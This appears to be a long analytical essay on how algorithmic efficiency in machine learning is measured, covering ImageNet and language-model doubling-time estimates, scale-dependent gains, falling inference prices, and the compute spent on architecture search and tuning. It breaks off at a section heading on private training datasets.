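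CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 80.5% in 2011 to 94%, and the paper attributes the whole rise to algorithms rather than compute. Some of the rise comes from averaging the network's predictions over altered copies of each test image. Without this averaging, the fastest method reaches 93.2%.

In 2026, gains on such well-tuned recipes could be very small. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes AI agents that cut the time to reach 96% accuracy by about 5%, from 26.4 to 25.1 seconds, without changing the network. The agents trained for 42 epochs instead of 45 and shortened the warm-up. They also skipped most of the accuracy checks during training, which saves time but doesn't make the network learn faster.

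The best training method also depends on the target accuracy. In *Temperon* (2026), a comparison of training methods on a fixed 110-layer ResNet, a rival method reached every intermediate accuracy target fastest but could not reach some of the harder ones.

### Gains that grow with scale

The most detailed ablations are of language models. Gundlach and colleagues took a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, changed one component at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same score. Most changes made little difference. A newer activation function reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, a newer way of encoding word positions by 1.44, and a modern optimizer by 1.67. The largest reduction, a factor of 1.87, came from moving the normalization step to the start of each block.

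Gundlach and colleagues also put four old components back into a modern Transformer at once. Based on the results for each component separately, the model should have needed 3.55 times as much compute, but it needed only 1.33 times as much, or 2.7 times by another reading of the training curves. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in the Model T because the parts around it don't fit it. Removing one part from a modern system can similarly exaggerate its importance.

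To measure how fast the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows, Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes and fitted a scaling law to each. The reducible part of the error fell as compute to the power 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. To match a Transformer whose compute grows tenfold, an LSTM's compute must grow by a factor of

10^(0.093 / 0.067) = 10^1.39 ≈ 24

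so the Transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in its compute. The early-style Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, so its disadvantage hardly changed with scale.

Extrapolating such curves is risky. The estimated total efficiency gain since 2012 is 3,360-fold, but it would be about 485-fold if the gap between the two exponents were a quarter smaller and about 36,000-fold if it were a quarter larger, even with the curve anchored to a measured result. The LSTM might also have scaled better with more tuning, since researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers.

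*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the usual formula for effective compute misspecified, because algorithmic progress has mostly favored large training runs. It describes an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to use them.

Evidence from vision suggests that some gains depend on scale, but less clearly than the LSTM result does. Putting the widest part of each block in the middle added 0.1 points to the accuracy of Liu and colleagues' smaller network and 0.8 to that of the larger one. Yet the architectural changes together cut the error by 15% in the smaller network and 13% in the larger. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, hybrids of convolution and attention slightly outperformed pure Vision Transformers when trained with little compute, but this advantage disappeared in larger models. Bello and colleagues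 found that widening a ResNet worked best when training lasted 10 epochs, while deepening it worked best at 350.

In vision, the counterpart of the switch from LSTMs to transformers may have been the earlier introduction of residual connections. Karpathy judged that residual connections and batch normalization matter only in networks much larger than the 1989 one. Training AlexNet-style networks and ResNets at many sizes, with the best recipe for each, would show whether the gap between them widens with compute. No one seems to have published such a comparison.

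An ablation can show that a change caused a gain in one network at one scale, because everything else stayed the same. Finding out how the changes interact takes many more runs. Bello and colleagues' ten changes have 1,024 possible combinations, and testing them all at a second scale would double the number of runs. Researchers instead add changes in one order or remove them one at a time, so the credit each change receives depends partly on which method they use and, if they add changes, on the order.

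## How the answer depends on the accuracy level chosen

Hernandez and Brown estimated that efficiency doubles every 16 months, and Erdil and Besiroglu estimated every nine months, but these rates may not hold at every accuracy level. A new method might reach 60% accuracy with a tenth of the compute the old method needed, and 80% accuracy with a thousandth. It might also reach 90%, which the old method could not reach with any amount of compute.

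### Cheaper old results and new records

Catch-up efficiency concerns accuracy levels that an earlier model has already reached, so researchers can measure it by comparing the compute used to train two models with the same score. Frontier advance means reaching an accuracy level that no earlier model had reached. It is harder to express in units of compute, because researchers have to estimate how much the older methods would have needed to reach that level. Usually nobody ran that experiment because it would have cost too much. The LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* points out that if somebody had massively scaled up a 2012 model at the time, we would now be measuring catch-up instead.

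The post also gives reasons why progress at the frontier and progress in catching up to it might run at different speeds. Developers who are catching up know that the result is possible, and often how others achieved it. They can also use the leading model to produce training data for a smaller one, or train the smaller model to imitate it (distillation). Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it imitated with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the original model. But better methods may matter more at the frontier if extra compute brings smaller and smaller gains there.

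Every network in Hernandez and Brown's experiment learned from scratch on the same labeled photographs, so none used distillation. So if the rate of progress on ImageNet depended on the accuracy level, the reason must be how error falls as compute grows.

### Two invented curves

Suppose that the error of an old method and a new one falls with compute C, measured in multiples of AlexNet's, as follows:

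old method: error = 15% + 25% / C^0.25

new method: error = 5% + 15% / C^0.25

Each method has an error floor that no amount of compute removes, perhaps because there are too few training images or because the design stops improving as it grows. Solving each equation for C gives the compute needed to reach each accuracy. The last column assumes that the new method came seven years after the old one.

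| Accuracy | Compute, old method | Compute, new method | Saving | Efficiency doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 0.034 | 30-fold | 17 months |
| 70% | 7.7 | 0.13 | 60-fold | 14 months |
| 80% | 625 | 1 | 625-fold | 9 months |
| 84% | 390,000 | 3.5 | 110,000-fold | 5 months |
| 85% | never reaches it | 5.1 | unlimited | – |
| 90% | never reaches it | 81 | unlimited | – |

The same two methods give a doubling time of 17 months or nine months, depending on the accuracy level at which we compare them. So the choice of level could in principle explain the whole difference between the two ImageNet studies. But the saving grows only because the curves have different shapes, and it would be the same at every accuracy level if both methods had the same floor and exponent.

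Curves from real networks can differ in shape too. Hernandez and Brown plotted accuracy against the compute used so far in training. GoogLeNet was more accurate than AlexNet at every amount of compute. VGG-11 needed more compute than AlexNet to reach any accuracy AlexNet could reach, including 1.4 times as much for the 79.1% target. Yet VGG-11 went on to 86.8% top-5 accuracy, which AlexNet never reached. VGG-11 therefore looks less efficient than AlexNet at the 79.1% target but infinitely more efficient at 86.8%. However, these curves are for single networks of a fixed size, and a larger AlexNet might have reached a higher accuracy.

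### Two accuracy levels on ImageNet

Hernandez and Brown worried that the rate of progress would depend heavily on the accuracy level, so they made a quick check at ResNet-50's 92.9% top-5 accuracy. EfficientNet-B1 reached it after 71 epochs. They report a doubling time of 17 months and were surprised how close this was to the 16 months at AlexNet's level.

Their table lists this gain as tenfold over four years, which would actually be a doubling every 14 months. The number of operations suggests a smaller gain. ResNet-50 trains for 90 epochs at 3.86 billion operations per image, and EfficientNet-B1 uses about 0.7 billion:

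(90 × 3.86) / (71 × 0.7) = 347 / 49.7 ≈ 7

A sevenfold gain over four years implies a doubling time of 17 months. The tenfold figure may have come from the paper's comparison of inference costs, in which EfficientNet-B0 matched ResNet-50 with ten times fewer operations. ResNet-50 and EfficientNet appeared only about three and a half years apart, and using that interval would shorten the doubling time to 15 months. These values are close to 16 months.

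Inference efficiency doubled every 15 months at AlexNet's accuracy level and every 13 months at ResNet-50's, so there is little sign that it improved faster at the higher level. This evidence is weak because it covers only two targets, roughly 57% and 76% top-1 accuracy, both well below the records of the 2020s. The older network also reached the target in each comparison, so the results don't show what happens at accuracy levels where an older method levels off.

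### Halving times from the fitted formula

Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the choice of accuracy level matters a great deal. Early models can reach an easy target with moderately more compute, which makes better algorithms look unimportant. They might need arbitrarily large amounts of compute to reach a hard target, in which case algorithms seem to explain nearly everything. To illustrate this, Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how fast the compute needed for several targets has fallen, using their own fitted formula rather than rerunning the earlier experiment.

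| Top-1 accuracy | Published halving time (months) | Recalculated for 2017 (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 7.66 |
| 70% | 7.46 | 7.45 |
| 80% | 6.71 | 6.69 |
| 84% | 5.35 | 5.36 |
| 88% | 0.67 | out of reach |

The recalculated column uses the published coefficients and AlexNet's 1.28 million training images. If the number of images stays the same, the formula's factor for data is a ceiling on accuracy, however much compute a team uses. Call this ceiling s and the target accuracy P. Then

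halving time in months = 12 × ln 2 × 0.154 / (0.159 + 0.019 × s(1 − s) / (s − P))

In this formula, 0.159 is the yearly improvement in the use of compute, and 0.019 is the yearly improvement in the use of data, which slowly raises the ceiling. Far below the ceiling, the data term has little effect and the halving time is close to eight months. As the target approaches the ceiling, the gap s − P approaches zero, so the data term grows without limit and the halving time shrinks toward zero.

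In 2017 the ceiling was 86.7%, so no amount of compute would have given 88% accuracy on those images. The halving time of 0.67 months (20 days) must therefore be based on a later date or more images. The same coefficients give that halving time only if the ceiling is about 88.1%, a tenth of a point above the target. It is so short because the target is so close to the ceiling, so it doesn't measure how fast researchers improved the best classifiers.

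Even the milder drop in halving time, from 7.7 months to 5.4, depends entirely on the estimate of 0.019, whose interval includes zero and negative values. If the true value were zero, the halving time would be 8.1 months at every accuracy below the ceiling, and if it were negative, progress would look slower at high accuracy. The ImageNet results are therefore consistent with the halving time depending on the accuracy level chosen, but they do not demonstrate it.

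### Why one study found 16 months and the other nine

The fitted formula suggests that the choice of accuracy level explains little of the difference between the studies. Erdil and Besiroglu give it as one of two explanations, saying that Hernandez and Brown chose a low level, which made progress look slow. The formula gives a halving time of 7.7 months at 60% accuracy, close to the level Hernandez and Brown used, and 6.7 months at 80%. That is a change of one month, while the studies differ by seven. Near AlexNet's accuracy, the formula still implies that efficiency doubled about twice as fast as Hernandez and Brown measured.

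Their other explanation is that retrained old networks benefit from modern software libraries. But faster libraries don't change the number of operations, which is what Hernandez and Brown counted.

Faster libraries could, however, have affected the nine-month estimate. For some networks, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated compute from the training time, often assuming that the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed. If a better library cut a run from three days to two, the estimated compute would fall by a third, even though the network performed just as many operations, and the apparent saving would show up in the fit as better algorithms. This would make nine months too short, rather than 16 months too long.

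The effect of better software libraries is probably small. Over seven years, a nine-month doubling time gives a gain of about 650-fold, which is 15 times the 44-fold gain in the experiment. Raising chips from 30% to 100% of their peak speed would explain only a factor of 3.3 of that difference. Most of the compute estimates also come from counting operations, and libraries don't change those counts.

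Statistical uncertainty is a simpler explanation, since the wide interval around the nine-month estimate includes 16 months. The studies also differ in ways unrelated to the accuracy level. Hernandez and Brown stopped training most of the newer networks partway through a 90-epoch schedule meant to produce the best final accuracy. A schedule tailored to AlexNet's accuracy would probably have used less compute. Erdil and Besiroglu used finished training runs and excluded networks designed by automated search. It seems best to treat 16 months and nine months as two rough estimates of the same rate, not as the rates at low and high accuracy.

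### Savings hidden in a first success

Hernandez and Brown think their figure may be far too low, for a reason that doesn't depend on which older accuracy level they chose. Their experiment starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out the reduction in compute that AlexNet itself brought. AlexNet reached an accuracy that no earlier system had reached, and scaling up the systems of 2011 to match it would have taken far more compute than AlexNet used, if that was possible at all.

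Their most concrete example compares DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games, with AlphaGo, the first program to beat a top professional at Go. They suggest that a scaled-up DQN could easily have needed at least 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo to play Go equally well. A more extreme comparison is with brute-force search through every possibility, which is the alternative to a good algorithm if one goes back far enough. Almost any later method needs astronomically less compute than that. They conclude that new capabilities might represent a 100-fold or greater gain in algorithmic efficiency, and that progress on a task may often be faster before anyone succeeds at it than afterward.

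The argument is right that comparisons starting from the first time a result was achieved understate progress, since they leave out the reduction in compute that made the result feasible. But the size of that reduction is a guess, because nobody scaled up a DQN in this way. If we multiplied the 44-fold gain by 100, the total would be 4,400-fold and the doubling time seven months. A guess of 10 or 10,000 would give a quite different answer.

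AlexNet is also an awkward example because its own leap came before the seven years the experiment covers, so it isn't part of the progress made during them. The hidden savings from those years are the ones that let later networks, such as GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, reach accuracy levels AlexNet could not. Hernandez and Brown accept that some comparisons of this kind give astronomical numbers that mean little, and recommend looking at the whole curve of performance against compute instead.

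### The comparison run backward

The missing half of the experiment would measure how much compute the old networks need to match the new ones. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed running both halves for chess programs and offered up to $10,000 for the results. One match would measure how little compute a modern engine needs to beat a 1990s engine running on its usual hardware. The other would measure how much compute the old engine needs to beat the modern one running on modern hardware. In his invented example, the modern engine needs only 1/100 of the old hardware's compute to win, while the old engine needs 10,000 times the new hardware's compute.

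Christiano expects matches on old and new hardware to give different answers because programmers write each engine for the computers of its day. A match on old hardware measures absolute improvement, but may understate it, since people have stopped working on playing well with so little compute. A match on new hardware measures absolute improvement plus adaptation to bigger computers. Hernandez and Brown's experiment corresponds to the match on old hardware.

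Chess engines show how large the difference can be. According to a reply to Christiano from someone who had benchmarked them, doubling an engine's compute adds about 300 points to its rating when it has very little compute, but only about 30 after roughly ten doublings. An engine 300 points behind would then need one doubling to catch up at the low end, but ten doublings, or about 1,000 times as much compute, at the high end.

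For ImageNet, the fitted formula gives a rough idea of what the reverse test might find. With AlexNet's training images and the methods of 2012, a network would need about 100,000 times AlexNet's compute to reach 80% top-1 accuracy and about 450 million times to reach 84%, and it would never reach 86%. All three cases are far outside the range of Erdil and Besiroglu's data, where they warn that the formula may not hold.

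An actual test would first have to define what counts as an AlexNet. Training the original network for longer would not be enough, since its accuracy had almost stopped rising by the end of training. Hernandez and Brown define scaling up a 2012 model as adding compute, parameters, enough data to avoid overfitting and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that." They first considered asking what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a huge amount of compute, but nobody can observe that. They also considered giving the problem to physicists and mathematicians who knew nothing of modern methods, but this would have been very expensive. The more tuning a test allows, the more of the later progress is included in the old network.

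### Catch-up and frontier rates in language models

*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates how fast the training compute needed to reach a given score fell for language models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, it fits a line over time to the compute of the models that reached the score with less than any model before them. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines. Ho and colleagues estimated a fall of about threefold a year from earlier models, counting only the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

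The individual lines range from a twofold fall per year at a score of 50 to a 30,000-fold fall at a score of 45. The rate does not increase steadily with the score, so much of the variation is probably noise from fitting lines to only a few models. In the discussion below the post, one reader blamed the high average on two models that had used unusually large amounts of compute for their scores. Leaving both out reduced the average to 44-fold and did not change the median. A harder objection to answer is that reasoning models do more of their computation when someone uses them, so training compute no longer fully measures the compute needed to reach a score.

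Epoch AI's essay on software progress estimates that the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. The essay also compares scores with compute held fixed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3, released five years earlier, and did much better on a broad test of knowledge. Converting that improvement into compute gives a gain of only two- to fivefold a year.

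The effect of better algorithms is harder to isolate in the progress of the best models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single capability scale, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), and a year's progress is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. This rate includes growth in compute as well as better algorithms.

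Growing compute budgets affect catch-up and frontier rates differently. Gundlach and colleagues note that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. Based on their scaling exponents, growth at that rate increases the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM about 1.7-fold a year, even if nobody invents anything. A measurement at a fixed score would not include this gain, because reaching that score does not require the ever-larger budgets used at the frontier.

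### The falling price of a fixed score

The largest recent reductions reported for reaching a fixed score are in price, not training compute. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report Epoch AI's estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. The estimate is based on the cheapest way to reach each score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. For example, the price of scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions fell from about 30 cents per question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months.

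This is the cost of using a finished model, so it includes much besides better training algorithms:

- cheaper and faster chips
- software that runs models more efficiently
- small models that imitate large ones
- lower profit margins as competitors appear, or sales at a loss that investors cover

The price can even fall while training compute rises, because a developer may choose a small model that is cheap to run and train it for much longer.

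In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated that the price of reaching a fixed score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and late 2025. To try to isolate the part due to algorithms, they first limited the effect of profit margins by looking only at models that anyone can download and run, since competition should keep the price of running those close to cost. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left about threefold a year. If the same threefold applied to Epoch AI's 13-fold fall, algorithms would account for a little over two-fifths of it on a logarithmic scale, though the two studies use different periods and benchmarks.

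How fast prices fall also depends on the score chosen. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that prices fell between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the milestone. On the PhD-level science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found a 31-fold fall per year for the highest range of scores and a 1.7-fold fall for the lowest. This gap may reflect how recently models reached each score as much as how difficult the score is, since models reached the highest scores most recently. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competition and better technology bring the price down.

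Prices fall much more slowly when measured in other ways. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used the posted prices of 3,208 models, not only the cheapest at each score, and adjusted them for quality. On this measure, prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models produce so much more text for each task. Although a given score became much cheaper to reach, Gundlach and colleagues similarly found that the average cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose, because newer models are larger and reason for longer.

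## Search and tuning compute that the estimates leave out

Both main ImageNet studies compare final training runs and leave out the compute spent beforehand on choosing designs and settings. Hernandez and Brown list this among their main limitations. They say it could bias the result in either direction, because automated design adds compute before the final run, while some better methods make networks easier to tune. Hernandez and Brown did not measure either effect.

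### Tuning, sweeps and architecture search

Hyperparameters are the settings that people choose before training starts, such as the learning rate and the number of layers. In hand tuning, a researcher trains a network, looks at the result, changes a setting and tries again. In a sweep, a program trains one network for each combination on a list, or for combinations drawn at random. Testing every combination of three values per setting takes nine runs with two settings but 729 with six.

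Architecture search also lets a program choose the layers and the connections between them. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used a small neural network, the controller, to propose designs. They trained each proposed network on the small images of CIFAR-10 and rewarded the controller according to that network's accuracy, so the controller's proposals gradually improved. They then tuned the best design with a conventional sweep over the learning rate and other settings.

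Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, reduced the compute needed by searching only for a small building block and stacking copies of it. Their network, NASNet, reached 82.7% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, 1.2 points above the best hand-designed network. Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, replaced the controller with simulated evolution. Their program repeatedly took a good network from a population of 100, changed it at random, trained the result and discarded the oldest network. Their design, AmoebaNet, reached 83.9%.

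Tan and Le don't say how much compute they used to find EfficientNet-B0. But they searched the same set of possible designs as *MnasNet* (2018), an earlier Google paper on networks for mobile phones, and that paper reports how much compute its search used.

| Search | Networks trained | Hardware | Chip-days | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | 12,800, for 50 epochs each | 800 K40 GPUs for 28 days | 22,400 | 2.5 × 10²¹ |
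| NASNet | 20,000 | 500 P100 GPUs for 4 days | 2,000 | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| AmoebaNet | 20,000, for 25 epochs each | 450 K40 GPUs for 7 days | 3,150 | 3.5 × 10²⁰ |
| MnasNet | 8,000, for 5 epochs each | 64 TPU v2 devices for 4.5 days | 288 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |

The first three FLOP estimates assume that the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed (about 4.3 trillion operations per second for a K40 and 10 trillion for a P100). The MnasNet estimate counts operations, assuming 0.4 billion multiply-adds per image. Assuming 30% of peak speed for MnasNet's hardware would make that estimate about ten times as high, but networks for mobile phones often use such chips inefficiently.

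The estimate for Zoph and Le is the least certain. The 28 days come from a footnote by Zoph and colleagues, who mistakenly label the 22,400 GPU-days as GPU-hours. A survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), says the search took two weeks, which would halve the figure. Counting operations gives about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, if the typical network was as large as one of the final designs. Even that estimate is more than 1,000 times the compute used to train AlexNet.

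The AmoebaNet row covers a single search. Real and colleagues ran evolution, a controller and random search five times each to compare them, which would have taken about 47,000 GPU-days in total. They also tried five configurations of the evolutionary method and eight learning rates for the controller.

### Adding the search to EfficientNet-B0

Suppose that Tan and Le's search, like MnasNet's, trained 8,000 networks for five epochs each, and that these networks averaged 0.4 billion operations per image, the search's target. Multiplying epochs by billions of operations per image, as in the earlier calculation of the 44-fold gain, gives a search cost of

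8,000 × 5 × 0.4 = 16,000

On the same scale, reaching AlexNet's accuracy takes 69.3 units of compute for AlexNet, 2.8 for ShuffleNet v2 and 1.56 for EfficientNet-B0. If the 16,000 units used for the search are divided evenly among N training runs, each EfficientNet-B0 run takes 1.56 + 16,000 / N.

| Training runs sharing the search | Cost per run | Compared with AlexNet | Compared with ShuffleNet v2 |
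|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,002 | 231 times more | 5,700 times more |
| 100 | 162 | 2.3 times more | 58 times more |
| 10,000 | 3.2 | 22 times less | 1.1 times more |
| Search not counted | 1.56 | 44 times less | 1.8 times less |

When search compute is included, EfficientNet-B0 uses less total compute than AlexNet only after about 240 training runs, and less than ShuffleNet v2 only after about 12,900. Over 10,000 runs, the search compute cuts EfficientNet-B0's 44-fold gain over AlexNet by about half.

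With larger networks, it takes fewer training runs to save as much compute as the search used, because each run saves more. Tan and Le searched only once, at the smallest size, and then enlarged the result to make EfficientNet-B1 through B7. They write that searching for the best proportions directly on a large model would take a prohibitive amount of compute. Reaching ResNet-50's accuracy takes about 347 units on the same scale with ResNet-50 and 50 with EfficientNet-B1, so the savings would equal the search compute after only 54 runs. Labeling an image takes 0.39 billion operations with EfficientNet-B0 and 4.1 billion with ResNet-50, so the savings from labeling alone would equal the search compute after about 17 billion images.

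These comparisons are unfair to EfficientNet in one respect, because they count the compute used in its search but leave out the compute used in the experiments behind AlexNet and ShuffleNet, which nobody seems to have recorded.

Including search compute also has little effect on the 16-month doubling time. If we add EfficientNet-B0's search compute to its total, divided over fewer than 12,900 runs, ShuffleNet v2 remains the most efficient model, and its result implies the same doubling time.

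### Research spending or production cost

Whether an estimate should include search compute depends on the question it is meant to answer. A drug company may spend a billion dollars finding a molecule and then make each pill for a few cents. The billion dollars matters for judging whether the research was worthwhile, but it isn't part of the cost of making another pill. Similarly, once Tan and Le had published the design of EfficientNet-B0, anyone could train it without repeating the search.

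If we count the search as research, the 44-fold gain still measures the fall in compute needed to train a network to AlexNet's accuracy using published designs. The search compute is then an input to research, like researchers' time, and affects estimates of how much progress a given research effort produces. If we count the search as part of training, we add its compute to the training total, which shrinks the efficiency gain and attributes more of the progress to compute. Either treatment is consistent if the search is counted exactly once. Leaving it out of both accounts makes it seem that finding the better design took no compute.

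When a design is widely used, it makes more sense to treat the search for it as research. But if a team runs a sweep for one network, trains that network once and never shares the settings, the sweep is part of the compute used to produce that network. Much tuning falls between these cases. Erdil and Besiroglu exclude networks found by search from their fit, which avoids the most compute-intensive searches, but the hand-designed networks they keep also needed tuning that their compute figures leave out.

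### Methods that made tuning cheaper

Better methods may also have reduced the number of trial runs. Hernandez and Brown note that some improvements greatly widen the range of settings under which models train stably and perform well. Batch normalization did this for the learning rate and residual connections for the number of layers. Standard recipes also give teams a good starting point. Most of Hernandez and Brown's reruns came fairly close to the published accuracy with very little tuning.

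Counting only final runs misses this saving. As an invented example, suppose that a team in 2012 needed 20 trial runs before its final AlexNet run, while a team in 2019 needed only two for EfficientNet-B0. If each trial costs as much as the final run, the total compute falls by a factor of

44 × (20 + 1) / (2 + 1) = 308

The true factor is unknown because there are no good records of how many trials teams ran in 2012. Modern recipes also have more settings to tune, and some work well only in combination, as Bello and colleagues found with weight decay. Later teams can copy those combinations, but finding them took compute. So standard recipes probably reduced the compute needed to train one more network, but they may not have reduced the total compute the field used for tuning.

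### Unreported tuning budgets

Papers rarely report how much tuning their results took. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Card and colleagues, 2019) checked 50 randomly chosen papers with experiments from a 2018 conference on language processing. Of these, 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% gave the range of values searched.

Dodge and colleagues propose reporting the accuracy that a team should expect from its best model after n trials. If the trials use randomly drawn settings, a team can calculate this from trials it has already run:

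expected best accuracy = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

V is the accuracy of one trial, and the sum runs over every accuracy v that occurred. The term in brackets is the probability that v is the best of n trials. Suppose that 5 of 50 trials reached 80% accuracy and the other 45 reached 75%. The expected best accuracy is 75.5% after one trial, 77.0% after five and 79.4% after 20. Using the same method, a team that runs 20 trials will on average report a result almost four points better than a team that runs one.

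The better method can depend on the tuning budget. When Dodge and colleagues compared two ways of classifying the sentiment of sentences, a simple statistical model did better than a convolutional network when each got fewer than about ten trials, and worse when each got more. They also estimated that reproducing a published result for BiDAF, a system that answers questions about a text, would take 55 trials and 18 GPU-days. The original paper mentioned no such tuning. The original team may have needed fewer trials if it already knew roughly which settings would work.

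*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proves that the formula for expected validation performance is biased, tends to give values that are too low, and produces poor confidence intervals. It proposes an unbiased alternative. In reply, *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) compares three such formulas and finds that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which model was better. The unbiased one varies more from sample to sample. Researchers still need to report the effect of tuning, whichever formula they use to estimate it.

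All of this evidence comes from language tasks, but newer ImageNet networks may also have had more tuning than older ones, which would make algorithmic progress look faster than it was.

### Cheaper searches and random search

Architecture search soon needed much less compute. Many later methods use weight sharing instead of training thousands of networks separately. They train one large network that contains all the candidate designs and use its parameters to score each candidate. *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours* (2019) describes a search that takes less than four hours on one GPU, almost 10,000 times faster than NASNet's.

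Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested whether sophisticated search methods were better than choosing designs at random. Earlier comparisons had tried only one random design in one paper and 24 in another. Li and Talwalkar tried more than 700 designs in about nine GPU-days by stopping unpromising training runs early. They also combined random search with weight sharing. The table shows some of the results on CIFAR-10.

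| Method | GPU-days | Average test error |
|---|---|---|
| AmoebaNet-B | 3,150 | 2.55% |
| NASNet-A | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| DARTS, a leading cheap method | 10 | 2.78% |
| Random search with weight sharing | 9.7 | 2.85% |
| Random search with early stopping | 9 | 3.03% |
| Earlier random search, 24 designs | 4 | 3.29% |

Random search with weight sharing came within 0.2 percentage points of NASNet-A's error using about 200 times fewer GPU-days, although the GPUs and the sets of possible designs differed. When Li and Talwalkar ran the whole procedure six times, the average error ranged from 2.85% to 3.00%, and the table shows the best of the six results. The 9.7 GPU-days listed for random search also leave out the runs they used to tune the search procedure.

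Other comparisons with random search gave mixed results. Zoph and colleagues found random search only slightly worse than their controller, and concluded that they had chosen a good set of possible designs. Real and colleagues found that both evolution and the controller beat random search. On NASBench-101, a collection of results for small image networks, *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) reports an average accuracy of 93.66% for the best of 2,000 random designs, compared with 94.18% for the best design available. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), evolution and random search each won on three of six varied tasks. A 2026 review, *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search*, says that random search often matches or beats structured methods on a fixed budget, because usually only a few settings matter much.

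*Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) notes that even a single random design can perform well when people have already limited the choice to good designs, and that many papers nevertheless omit a comparison with random search. The search space behind EfficientNet-B0 was limited in this way. Its layer counts and widths were based on MobileNetV2, a hand-designed network, with at most one layer more or fewer in each block and widths between 0.75 and 1.25 times the original. EfficientNet-B0 therefore owes much of its efficiency to earlier human designers, and a search using much less compute might also have found a similar network. If the search had used a hundredth of the assumed compute, EfficientNet-B0's total compute, including the search, would fall below ShuffleNet v2's after about 130 runs instead of 12,900.

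### Experiments and final runs at AI companies

No one seems to have published a field-wide estimate of how much compute went into experiments on image classifiers. The best recent figures are for companies that mainly develop language models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much of each company's spending on research and development compute went to the final training runs of released models.

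| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Total R&D spending was therefore about four to ten times the cost of the final runs. The AI newsletter Interconnects cites a similar split for Olmo 3, a language model from the research institute Ai2, with about 80% of compute going to R&D. The total is also growing. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending for 2025 at about $9 billion. Epoch AI also thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final run used less.

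These shares are rough. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI rely on press reports of investor documents that included projections for the last quarter of 2024, and on an assumption about how OpenAI spread its research costs over several years. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% if its video models are excluded. The shares also measure spending instead of operations, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do. The remaining spending includes producing synthetic training data and training models that the companies never released, so not all of it is search or tuning.

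Denain and Wu suggest that companies that trail the leaders can skip many experiments because they can learn what works from others. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits this idea, but Z.ai's share does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question. If they are right, much of the leaders' experimental compute is like a published architecture search, because one company pays for it and others benefit.

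The ImageNet doubling times would change if the ratio of total compute to final-run compute rose over time, but not if it stayed constant, because a constant ratio multiplies every network's compute by the same factor. Suppose total compute was twice the final run's in 2012 and ten times in 2022, and we count all of it as compute used to produce the network. Compute would then have grown by a factor five times larger than the records show. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, a fivefold increase in compute has the same effect as about 1.6 years of better methods. If the compute coefficient stayed the same, attributing that much progress to compute instead of algorithms would lengthen the efficiency doubling time from about 8 months to 9.5.

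## Private training datasets behind the later records

Estimates based on published results describe training data only by the number of images. From 2018 onward, the highest ImageNet scores came from models that first trained on a far larger collection (pretraining) and then on ImageNet's 1.28 million images (fine-tuning). Most of these larger collections belonged to Google or Facebook, and outsiders could not use them. The effect of their size is hard to separate from the effects of their contents and of the extra compute needed to train on them.

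### From automatic labels to captions

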